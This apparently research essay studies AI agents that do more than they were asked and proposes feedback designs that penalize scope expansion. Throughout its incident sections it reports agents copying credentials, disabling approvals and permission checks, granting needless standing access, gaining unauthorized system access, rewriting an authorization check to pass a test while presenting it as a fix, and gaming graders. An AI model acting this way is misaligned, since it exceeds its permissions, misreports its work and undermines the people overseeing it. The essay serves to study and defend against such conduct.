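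OpenAI separately tested one product setting, a written policy that tells the model when it must get the user's approval. In simulated workplaces, this policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. It made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, a better-trained model, whose rate was 3.4 percent without the policy and 3.0 percent with it.

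Neither wording nor settings explain where the inclination came from. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase in GPT-5.6 came from greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, and it saw stronger effects when standing instructions emphasized persistence. Rewards for finished tasks could teach persistence through the indirect route, but OpenAI did not test its suspicion by changing the rewards. Evaluators may also approve of persistence itself, like the automated judges that favored agents for repeating a failed tool call, so greater persistence in a model doesn't show which kind of reward produced it.

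Anthropic investigated the causes of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It identified two problems: recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned it most. Biased reasoning did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. This is evidence against outcome rewards as the source of the biased reasoning, but not necessarily as the source of the recklessness. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

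Imitation of human programmers is a plausible but largely untested explanation for why agents do more than they were asked. Programmers often reuse a password from their command history, add an exception to a script, or give a helper account every permission because that is quicker than choosing the ones it needs. A model that learned from their work might do the same even if it was never rewarded for it.

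Researchers could distinguish these three sources by running the same scenarios on copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, as Alparslan and colleagues did with questions about shutdown. A high rate of unrequested actions before any reinforcement learning would suggest imitation. A rise during training on preferences would suggest evaluators' approval, and a rise during training on checkable tasks would suggest outcome rewards.

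Agents shaped by approval should also make their overstepping visible, and one run from Qu and colleagues fits this prediction. A user asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to make a failing test pass. The agent rewrote the function that checks users' authorization so that it let everyone through, then presented the change as a fix. But agents routinely describe their edits, so a single case is weak evidence. Counting how often agents in the benchmark's logs mention or omit their overeager actions could provide a better test without any new runs.

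### Finishing a task and gathering power

Almost all the overstepping observed so far served the agent's task, but the documented cases differ in what remained after the agent finished.

| Action | Reported by | Purpose in the task | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a password from the command history | Qu and colleagues | To deploy the service | A saved copy of the password |
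| Cleaned out three machines the user had not named | OpenAI | To replace machines it could not find | No new access |
| Copied cached credentials to another machine | OpenAI | To restart a job that could not read its files | Copies of the credentials |
| Changed a safeguard in a deployment script | OpenAI | To deploy an emergency change | An exception to the safeguard, unless someone removed it |
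| Gave an hourly helper every available permission | OpenAI | To let the helper do its job | Broad, lasting access that the job did not need |

Only the last case is clearly instrumental expansion. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would check for failing code every hour, fix it and merge the result once certain conditions were met. Astra turned on every action available through the chat, source-control and task-system connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. This closely resembles the standing access in Response B. The case is weak evidence of a general tendency, since enabling everything may just have been the easiest way to make the helper work. It is also one of four examples that OpenAI chose to publish, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

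In a possible parallel, Anthropic's monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled. The subagents had more freedom than they should have had, but they may have used it only for the task.

The benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting accumulation, because each run takes place in its own workspace and the agent cannot carry anything into the next task. Some scenarios do offer lasting access, but the results are hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues had 15 scenarios that tempted agents to install something permanent and 13 that tempted them to take administrator rights. Their checks flagged no agent for doing either in the runs for which they published a breakdown, but they attribute zeros like these to blind spots in the checks. In one *SNARE* scenario, an agent could install a permanent hook that runs whenever someone opens a command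 line. Nineteen of the 20 combinations of product and model triggered a flag in that scenario, but under *SNARE*'s counting rule a leftover file would have been enough to trigger one.

The developers' findings on motive also suggest that agents were trying to finish their tasks. OpenAI's monitor found no level 4 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. These findings are evidence against a hidden plan to gain power, but they are less informative about whether agents learned power-seeking as a habit during training, because a habit doesn't require such a plan.

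Researchers could look for a habit of gathering power by giving an agent a long series of unrelated tasks in the same workspace, then comparing the permissions it holds at the end with those the tasks required. An agent that oversteps only to finish its work would be left with passwords and exceptions that some task had needed, while one with the habit would also hold access that no task had needed.

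## Trials of appraisal reforms

Employers have tried for decades to improve how supervisors judge their staff, and researchers have tested some of these reforms on people at work. Most of the reforms are meant to make evaluators agree with one another or with an expert, but evaluators can agree more and still give as much credit for expansion. Suppose a manager doubles her staff and her department gains nothing from it. One supervisor rates her 6 out of 7 and another rates her 4. If they meet and both settle on 5, they agree, but her average rating hasn't changed, so she gets as much credit for the extra staff as before.

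### Hiding who evaluates

An employee who knows whose opinion counts can concentrate on pleasing that person. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (De Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hiding the evaluator's identity would prevent this. The experiment covered 3,785 junior state employees in two Chinese provinces. All were recent graduates on two-year contracts, working as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of them badly wanted a permanent post, and only about 40 percent of such employees get one.

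Each employee had two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative leader, who both gave her work. The researchers picked one supervisor at random as the evaluator, and only his rating would count. They told two-thirds of the employees at the start which supervisor it was, and told the rest that they would find out only at the end. They did not tell any of the supervisors. Nine months later both supervisors rated each employee from 1 to 7, and up to five colleagues rated her anonymously.

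Hiding the evaluator's name might help because it reduces what an employee can expect to gain by pleasing one supervisor. Suppose there are two supervisors. An hour spent pleasing one raises his rating of her by 1 unit, and an hour of work that both value raises each rating by 0.8. If she knows which supervisor will evaluate her, she does better by pleasing him. If each is equally likely to be the evaluator, an hour spent pleasing one raises her expected rating by only 0.5, while the shared work still raises it by 0.8.

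The ratings fit this reasoning. When employees knew which supervisor was the evaluator, he rated them 0.31 points higher than the other supervisor did, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers had chosen the evaluator at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in generosity between the supervisors. There was no clear gap when employees did not know who the evaluator was.

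Much of the effort directed at a known evaluator was real work. Employees who knew their evaluator were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they improved more in the parts of the job that he cared about. De Janvry and colleagues could not observe flattery or personal favors, such as making the evaluator's tea or collecting his children from school, but they found indirect signs of them. For example, evaluators gave higher ratings to employees from their own home county, but only when the employee knew who the evaluator was. If evaluators simply favored people from home, they should have done so in both groups.

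Hiding the evaluator also improved performance on most of the available measures.

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' average rating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who was not the evaluator (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1–7) | +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Monthly pay, all employees | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +116 yuan (6.2%) |

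The pay figures are the most informative because they do not depend on anyone's yearly rating. Basic salaries were fixed, so the difference in pay came from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. For nurses, the difference was worth nearly six extra night shifts a month, although this estimate is imprecise because there were only 193 nurses. The colleagues' ratings are less independent because colleagues, like supervisors, can be impressed by visible activity. However, employees had little reason to court colleagues, who had no say in promotions.

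About a quarter of the employees dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors moved to other posts, but the rate was similar in both groups. Some supervisors in the first group found out that they were the evaluator. This doesn't seem to explain the results, since the gap in ratings was almost identical among those who had not found out.

The experiment did not measure scope expansion or empire building, and hiding the evaluator's identity might not reduce either. It reduces the benefit of pleasing one particular supervisor. If both supervisors admire employees who expand their scope, doing so would help an employee's evaluation as much as before, and she might even put more effort into it. Hiding the evaluator's identity also weakens the reward for useful work that only one supervisor notices. In this trial, the shift in effort seems to have been beneficial overall,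 but de Janvry and colleagues warn that the method may not help where one supervisor is clearly the better judge.

### Charging managers for capital

A charge for capital acts on expansion more directly. Ordinary earnings subtract the interest on a firm's debt but nothing for the money that shareholders have put in, so a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can treat that money as free. Residual income removes this advantage:

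residual income = operating profit after tax − (cost of capital × capital employed)

If capital costs 10 percent a year, a $100 million expansion that earns $7 million lowers residual income by $3 million, so a bonus based on residual income also falls. Such bonuses are an alternative to Jensen's remedy of burdening the firm with debt. The consulting firm Stern Stewart sold an adjusted version of residual income as Economic Value Added, or EVA, and had more than 300 clients by the late 1990s.

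Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, compared 40 firms that began basing managers' pay on residual income with 40 similar firms that kept traditional bonuses. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, report that, relative to the comparison firms, the adopters' asset sales rose by 100 percent and their new investment fell by 21 percent. Their share repurchases, which return cash to shareholders, rose by 112 percent, and their sales per dollar of assets rose by 14 percent. The adopters had been investing more than the comparison firms, so the change looks like a retreat from expansion.

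The effect on shareholders is less clear. A fall in investment helps them only if managers dropped bad projects, and Wallace could not tell which projects they dropped. The firms also chose to adopt the scheme, and some may have restructured at the same time or adopted it because they already expected higher profits. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace report in *Economic value added* (1998) that the stock market reacted only weakly to the changes.

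Later researchers questioned whether investment had really fallen. *The Long-Term Effect of Economic Value Added Adoption* points out that Wallace's result had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and that his statistical model explained only 1 percent of the variation in new investment. In a 1999 study of about 70 adopters, Robert Kleiman found no significant fall.

### What the firm paid for before

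Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, offers an explanation for the conflicting results, based on an argument found in accounting textbooks since 1965. Suppose a manager can choose among three equal-sized projects that return 20, 12 and 7 percent. Debt costs 5 percent, and capital as a whole costs 10 percent.

| Basis of the bonus | Projects the manager accepts | Reason |
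|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 20%, 12% and 7% | Each earns more than the interest on debt |
| Average return on investment | 20% only | Adding the 12% project would lower the average to 16% |
| Residual income | 20% and 12% | Each earns more than the full cost of capital |

A firm that switches from earnings to residual income should therefore invest less, and one that switches from average return should invest more. A study that includes both kinds of firm could find no change in investment.

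Balachandran identified 181 adopters and, among those with financial data, could establish the previous bonus scheme for 123. Investment across the 123 firms as a whole did not change. At the 67 firms that had based bonuses on earnings, investment had risen by 2.0 percent of assets in a year under the old scheme but fell by 1.2 percent in the first year of the new one. At the 56 firms that had based bonuses on returns, it had fallen by 0.2 percent and then rose by 2.8 percent. The difference between the two groups persisted in several versions of the analysis, though the change within each group often did not. Spending on research, which lowers all three measures equally, did not change, so a general shift in strategy is a less likely explanation.

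The capital charge is therefore more selective than Wallace's results suggest. It discourages expansion that earns less than it costs, and can encourage worthwhile expansion that another scheme had suppressed. Wallace's sample was probably weighted towards firms where the first effect would dominate. Among the firms whose earlier scheme Balachandran could identify, 60 percent of Wallace's had based pay on earnings, compared with 49 percent of Kleiman's.

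*The Long-Term Effect of Economic Value Added Adoption* also reports a new test on 89 adopters, each matched with a similar firm. It agrees with Wallace that new investment fell, but it finds no change in asset sales and a fall in share repurchases. These findings deserve little weight because the test can show a fall where none occurred. It measures whether the gap between an adopter and its match before adoption predicts how the gap changes afterwards, and a negative relationship is counted as a decrease. Suppose one adopter invests $30 million more than its match before adoption and $3 million more afterwards, while another invests $30 million less before and $3 million less afterwards. The average gap has not changed, but the test gives a coefficient of −0.9, which would count as a large fall. Gaps tend to shrink like this by chance, because unusually high or low spending seldom lasts.

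### Underinvestment and other costs of the charge

Managers pay the capital charge every year, but some investments take years to earn anything. For example, a $100 million project might earn nothing for three years and $40 million a year after that. At a 10 percent capital charge, it would lower residual income by $10 million in each of the first three years. A manager who expects to change jobs before the fourth year has good reason to refuse the project, even though it would be very profitable for the firm.

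Biddle and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where a large aircraft order may not show up in earnings for five or ten years. Instead of earnings, Boeing used a measure based on projected cash flows. Another remedy is a "bonus bank", which holds back part of each bonus and cancels it if later results are poor. About 30 percent of the firms in Balachandran's sample used a bonus bank or another multiyear contract.

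Charging for one resource can also shift costs elsewhere. After adopting EVA, a manufacturer on the American west coast reportedly paid up to 15 percent more for some parts so that it could buy them in small batches and hold less inventory. The formula also covers only what appears in the accounts, so a manager who gains a veto over another department's decisions is not charged for it, although that may be the more valuable form of expansion.

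### Training raters and describing the standard

Many reforms try to improve the evaluator's judgment without changing the reward. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn what each dimension of a job covers and what good and bad performance on it look like. They then rate practice examples and compare their scores with experts' agreed scores. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces the method to a 1981 proposal by John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley. Earlier training had warned raters about typical errors, with inconsistent results.

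Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled over four times as many studies as the previous meta-analysis and concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate. The gains were greatest in how well raters distinguished between people on each dimension and how accurately they registered what people had done.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments rather than ordinary appraisals, and the training does not always work with experienced professionals. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or not, then had them rate trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. The trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and experienced surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot.

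"Accuracy" in these studies usually means agreement with the experts. If the experts give a 6 to a manager who enlarges her team without need, training will teach other raters to do the same, whereas if they agree on a 3 because the team did not need to grow, it should reduce credit for expansion. Raters whose practice examples never combine good work with unneeded expansion will have to invent their own rule for such cases.

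Behaviorally anchored scales describe the conduct that earns each rating instead of using labels such as "excellent" and "poor". On a scale for the use of resources, the top might read "finishes the project with the assigned staff and returns what it did not need", and the bottom "asks for more staff without showing a need". A supervisor using that form would find it awkward to give top marks for a larger team. A scale for "leadership" whose top point reads "takes on responsibilities beyond the role" would have the opposite effect.

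*New approaches to dealing with performance management* (Murphy and DeNisi, 2023) describes the record of better scales and rater training as mixed. Detailed anchors, the descriptions of behavior that go with each rating, can also leave initiative uncredited, because nobody can describe every useful act in advance. An employee who solves a problem that the form's designers did not foresee may match none of the descriptions.

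### More raters, calibration and accountability

Employers can also spread the judgment over more people. Multi-source appraisal, often called 360-degree feedback, adds ratings from colleagues and subordinates to the supervisor's. In a calibration meeting, supervisors compare their draft ratings and adjust them before they become final. A simple model shows what either can achieve:

rating = value of the work + shared credit for expansion + the evaluator's own leaning

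Suppose evaluators' own leanings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and all evaluators add 0.5 points for expansion. If the leanings are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across four ratings and 0.25 across sixteen. Neither averaging more ratings nor holding a calibration meeting that only corrects for strict and lenient supervisors removes the 0.5 points added for expansion.

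Extra evaluators can reduce the shared credit if they see harm that the supervisor misses. A supervisor may notice only that a manager's team has grown, while people in the department that lost those staff know what it can no longer do. De Janvry and colleagues cite a related study of a Chinese newspaper by Yanhui Wu, in which reporters' work improved when middle-ranking and top editors both made editorial decisions. Their own trial is less informative about multi-source appraisal because co-workers' ratings had no consequences. If those ratings had counted towards promotion, employees would have had a reason to seek their co-workers' favour as well.

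Accountability means that evaluators must justify their ratings, and its effect probably depends on whom they must justify them to. A supervisor who has to defend a high rating to the person who pays for the extra staff will probably think about what the staff achieved, while one who has to defend a low rating face to face with the employee may raise it instead. These are plausible predictions, not trial results, and the workplace evidence on accountability and calibration is thinner than the evidence on rater training.

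A cruder way to control ratings is to fix how many people can receive each one. Murphy and DeNisi discuss General Electric's forced distribution, which set the share of employees that managers had to rate as outstanding or unsatisfactory. Other companies copied it without hard evidence that it worked. Such a rule prevents a lenient supervisor from rating everyone highly, but it does not affect which employees rank highest. If supervisors admire expansion, the rule might even make employees compete harder to expand.

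### Less credit for expansion, or more consistent ratings?

DeNisi and Murphy (2017), in *Performance appraisal and performance management*, reviewed a century of research on appraisal, including work on scales, training and sources of ratings. In their later article they conclude that there is little evidence that appraisal systems, as typically run, improve performance at any level. They suggest that part of the problem is employers' reluctance to act on the results. Merit raises are usually 2 to 3 percent, and raises much below 7 percent do little to motivate people. The Chinese employees were competing for a permanent job, which may be why a small change in procedure affected their work so much.

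Some employers have responded by dropping ratings, an idea that Adler, Campion and colleagues (2016) debated when dissatisfaction with appraisal was at a record high. Murphy and DeNisi oppose dropping them because employers still have to decide whom to promote and how much to pay. Without a formal rating, a supervisor's admiration for expansion could still influence those decisions, and that influence would be harder to detect.

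A reform's popularity is also poor evidence that it works. Murphy and DeNisi cite Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein's study of fashionable management techniques such as total quality management. Firms that adopted the techniques performed no better, but their chief executives' pay rose, whether or not the firms had really put them into practice. A new appraisal system could likewise earn its sponsor credit for visible initiative without improving anyone's judgment.

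| Reform | Does it make ratings more consistent? | Does it reduce credit for expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the evaluator | Yes, the average gap between two supervisors' ratings shrank by 0.10 points | Untested, and unlikely if both supervisors like expansion |
| Charging for capital | Not its purpose | Yes, for expansion that earns less than its capital costs |
| Frame-of-reference training | Usually, by bringing raters closer to the experts | Only if the experts' scores do |
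| Behaviorally anchored scales | Mixed results | Only if the descriptions do |
| Multi-source ratings and calibration | They should even out individual leanings | Only if someone involved sees the cost |
| Rater accountability | Depends on the audience | Depends on the audience |

Only the capital charge puts a price on expansion, which is possible because accountants already measure capital and estimate its cost. The other reforms depend on somebody deciding that unneeded expansion should lower a rating.

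None of these trials counted useful initiative and unneeded expansion separately. A reform that cut both by a fifth could look like a success or a failure, depending on which was counted. Wallace's 21 percent fall in investment, for example, could reflect fewer wasteful projects, fewer good ones or both. In a better trial, independent experts would classify each project or unrequested task before the reform starts, without knowing who will propose it. Researchers would then compare how many of each kind employees still take on.

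## Feedback protocols that do not reward expansion

Developers who collect feedback on AI agents can adapt each of these workplace reforms and, unlike employers, can record every action and repeat the same task many times. However, each reform runs into a new difficulty when applied to AI feedback.

| Workplace reform | Counterpart in AI feedback | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorally anchored scales | Anchored levels for scope, scored separately from quality | The right level depends on the task |
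| Frame-of-reference training | Practice comparisons for raters and automated judges | Someone must label runs for scope as well as success |
| Multi-source ratings | Scope scores from the people whose systems the agent changed | Simulated tasks have no such people |
| Hiding the evaluator | Rotating raters or judges | A reward model already averages over raters |
| Charging for capital | Charging for access, tools and lasting changes | No ledger shows what the agent gained |
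| Bonus banks | Scoring after the consequences appear | Unneeded access rarely causes visible harm |

### Giving scope its own score

If evaluators give a single overall rating, an agent that makes a good repair can score well even if it had access it didn't need. Evaluators could instead score the quality of the requested work and its scope separately, using a form that describes the conduct at each level, such as "kept access after the task ended".

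The descriptions also have to fit the task. Reading customer records is excessive for repairing a query but necessary for answering a customer's complaint. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, deal with this by rating each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and leaving something permanent behind. They also set a level of authority that is sufficient for each task, and count only what exceeds it:

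excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

If a repair needs a permanence rating of 0.3 and the agent's monitoring task rates 0.9, the excess is 0.6. Someone still has to choose the 0.3, and Qu and colleagues point out that users rarely list what is off-limits. Setting the level before anyone sees a run would help, because evaluators might otherwise raise it after seeing an impressive result.

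Raters could then practice on runs that experts have already scored. The most useful practice pairs would contain equally good repairs, only one of which leaves the agent with standing access. The closest test for automated judges is the rubric that Quinn and colleagues derived from runs with known outcomes. With the rubric, the judge passed fewer failed runs, but its overall agreement with the outcomes did not improve significantly. Those outcomes recorded only success, so a rubric for scope would need examples labeled for scope.

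The people affected by an expansion may be better judges of it than the person who requested the work. In the sales-report example, the employee sees a working report, while the warehouse administrator sees a new permanent permission and the owner of the second job finds changed code. The administrator and the job owner could score scope, and the employee could score quality. In a simulated task, another model would have to play the administrator, and developers would need to check that model for a bias toward expansion too.

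### Why hiding the evaluator may matter less

Chinese state employees spent less effort on pleasing one person when they were not told which of two supervisors would rate them. An AI agent trained with a reward model usually has no one person to please, because the scores already reflect something close to the average rater's preferences.

Suppose half the raters give 1 extra point for standing access and the other half give none. Standing access then adds an average of 0.5 points, whether the score comes from a randomly chosen rater or from a reward model that has learned the raters' average. Training on the expected score reinforces the access equally in both cases, so concealing the rater's identity does not reduce the reinforcement.

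Rotating judges could help where one automated judge supplies every score. If only one of four judges gives a point for standing access, using all four equally reduces the average credit from 1 to 0.25. If all four give the point, the average stays at 1. Concealing the grader might also matter for an agent that can recognize it, since Højmark and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded changed the model's behavior.

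### A working charge for length

OpenAI already charges for size in HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, so padding can raise the score. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' work, the adjustment is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

on a 100-point scale. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,228 characters, so its score fell by 3.6 points, from 64.1 to 60.5.

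The original HealthBench has a steeper charge, 2.99 points per 500 characters, which greatly changes the ranking.

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score of the eight models OpenAI compared. However, OpenAI uses the penalty to adjust evaluation scores, not as a training reward, and did not tell the models about it in their prompts. These figures therefore can't show how training with the penalty would change a model.

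Length is also easier to penalize than scope, because a computer can count characters exactly. But the formula penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length. A penalty for scope should exempt whatever the task requires, as Tu and Tu's does.

### Charging for expansion during training

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a training penalty for breaking rules on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computer and an outside service, and its instructions limited how often it could use the service. The agent could get more real work done by exceeding the limit. Shen rewarded one copy of the model for the work alone. Another copy received the same reward, minus 1 for any run in which it broke a rule.

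| | Before training | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (0–1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit (0–1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The copy rewarded for work alone is good evidence for the indirect route. No evaluator approved of the extra use, but training nearly tripled the share of runs that broke a rule. The charge reduced that share to well below its starting level without making the agent avoid permitted use. When Shen raised the limit, the charged copy used the larger allowance in 93.8 percent of attempts. Each figure comes from only 48 attempts, and the charge only partly reversed the habit in a model that had already learned it.

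Shen also gives the condition for a flat charge λ to work. It must be larger than the gap between the best score available by breaking the rules and the best score available within them:

λ > best rule-breaking score − best compliant score

With a smaller penalty, breaking the rules is still the best strategy. A flat penalty also gives an agent that has broken one rule no reason to follow the others.

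*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines a charge that grows with each violation:

reward = task success − λ × (number of tool calls the policy would deny)

The method trains only on successful runs that contain no denied calls, not directly on this number. In a comparison that kept every success, 26 of 71 cases with a denied call involved a change that the user had requested but the policy refused. A fixed policy can therefore penalize an agent for doing what the user asked if nobody checks the policy against the request.

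Tu and Tu's reward gives 0.60 for success and 0.10 for correctly referring a matter to a person, and subtracts 0.20 for each unit of excess authority. Other things equal, a successful run with one unit of excess scores 0.40 more than a failed run with none, so the penalty does not favor failure. Training on 1,500 tasks raised the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. Most of that gain came from completing more tasks, since successful runs with excess authority fell only from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. Without a copy trained on the same tasks but with no penalty, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed. The result comes from the best of three training runs.

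The restraint did not transfer reliably to other tasks. On an outside benchmark, the trained model chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.2 percent for the original. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modeled on that benchmark, the rate fell to 38.1 percent. Shen found better transfer on 32 unfamiliar release tasks whose requirements changed midway. The penalized copy finished without a violation in 89.1 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the copy rewarded only for work.

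A penalty for breaking rules can also teach an agent to do nothing, because inaction violates none. When Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on a penalty alone in *RLVP*, task success fell to zero in every run. They recommend keeping the reward for success and also rewarding compliant alternatives, such as checking a precondition before acting. On a set of command-line tasks, adding the penalty to the success reward cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The agents finished only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result may not hold for more capable agents.

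### Charging for what the agent could do next

A list of forbidden permissions will miss any that its authors did not foresee. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Designers choose several auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and compare what the agent could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

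adjusted reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where Qᵢ is the best result the agent could get on auxiliary goal i.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to copy customer records, run jobs overnight and edit dashboards, and that the agent could score 2, 4 and 4 on them after doing nothing. Repairing the query changes the scores to 2, 4 and 5, a total change of 1, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.1. Taking standing access changes them to 8, 4 and 6, a total change of 8, so the penalty is 0.8. The formula therefore penalizes instrumental expansion even if the user approved the action.

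The formula penalizes losses as well as gains, which discourages an agent from causing damage. But it would also penalize an agent for giving up access it doesn't need.

AUP also requires calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, which is unrealistic for a language model working in a company's systems. It gives designers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do something harmful. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) introduces AUP as a way to limit side effects and acknowledges that it does not offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

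Overman and Bayati adapt the idea to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. They raise λ after a bad outcome and lower it after a good one. In their tests, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the chosen target. The method chooses among an agent's proposed actions without retraining the agent.

This version would have an odd advantage with overseers who like expansion, because their approval would increase the penalty on it. An overseer who admires standing access scores it higher than doing nothing, and the formula penalizes any difference between the two scores. The drawback is that the formula would penalize useful work in the same way.

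### Scoring after the consequences

A rater who sees Response B on the day of the repair has to guess what the standing access will lead to, and the agent's own message can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, addresses this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a score.

In theory, an agent scored on the result an evaluator expects can raise its score by making the evaluator too optimistic. If the score instead depends on what happens afterward in a simulator that never sees the agent's message, optimistic wording no longer helps in this way. The simulator will make mistakes, but the agent cannot influence them through what it writes.

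Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while customers' real benefit fell, because the assistants learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
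|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The nearly equal ratings before the outcome show how little an immediate score can reveal. A shopper soon discovers that a television has the wrong resolution, but unneeded access can sit harmlessly in a system for years. If standing access leads to a breach in one month out of 200, a rater who sees one simulated month will see no breach 99.5 percent of the time, and may reward the access for being convenient. Developers could show raters the average harm over many simulated months, or include routine burdens such as the time a security review takes.

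Hindsight also doesn't help when a rater knows the consequences and still likes expansion. It may even strengthen the indirect route, because access that actually helps with later tasks will make the outcome look better.

### Approval without rewards from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. In MONA, training favors the action with the highest value of

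immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only when the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile.

In an earlier example, extra access lowered the agent's immediate score by 0.3 points and added 0.1 to each later score, so it raised the total score in an episode with ten later tasks. Under MONA, only the loss of 0.3 counts, however many tasks follow, so later rewards no longer reinforce the access. But if the overseer predicts that the access will be useful and adds 0.5 for it, the total is +0.2 and training reinforces the access. MONA therefore fails if the overseer approves of expansion. It could even make that approval matter more, because all the agent's credit for future benefits now comes from the overseer.

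Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on tests it had not written. In another, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries. In the last, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera to score twice.

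In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA in the camera setting with a learned overseer instead of a perfect one. In the original project's data, agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. Under the learned overseer, the agent still did not cheat, but its best rate of doing the task as intended was 11.9 percent, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect one. These training runs were short, so longer ones might recover some of the loss.

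MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and an agent can acquire a permission in one step. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They also argue against basing approval on outcomes. In the loan setting, they had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed copy detected these hints. Simulated outcomes can correct an evaluator's optimism, but they can also restore the agent's incentive to set up later steps.

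### A form for the sales report

A practical protocol for the sales report could combine a separate scope score, judgment by the people affected, and a charge.

| Part of the form | Who fills it in | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Requested work | The employee, using test results | 4 if the repair is correct and tested, 2 if the report runs with an error, 0 if it still fails |
| Further work | The employee | For each item, 0 to 2 for its value if completed, or half that value if only suggested |
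| Scope | The warehouse administrator and the owner of any changed job, using system records | For each action, 0, 1 or 2 points, as described below |

An action gets 0 scope points if it was within the authorized scope or if someone with authority approved it. An unapproved action gets 1 point if it is easy to undo and gives the agent nothing lasting. It gets 2 if it is hard to undo, or if it leaves the agent with continuing access or a permanent task. The final score is

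requested work + further work − c × scope points

where c is the charge per point.

Both responses get 4 for the repair. Suppose the employee values the rewritten second job at 2, the monitoring at 1 and the standing access at 0. Response A gets 1 for suggesting the rewrite, and Response B gets 3 for doing all three. B also gets 5 scope points: 1 for the rewrite, 2 for the monitoring and 2 for the access.

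| | No charge | c = 0.3 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Response B | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

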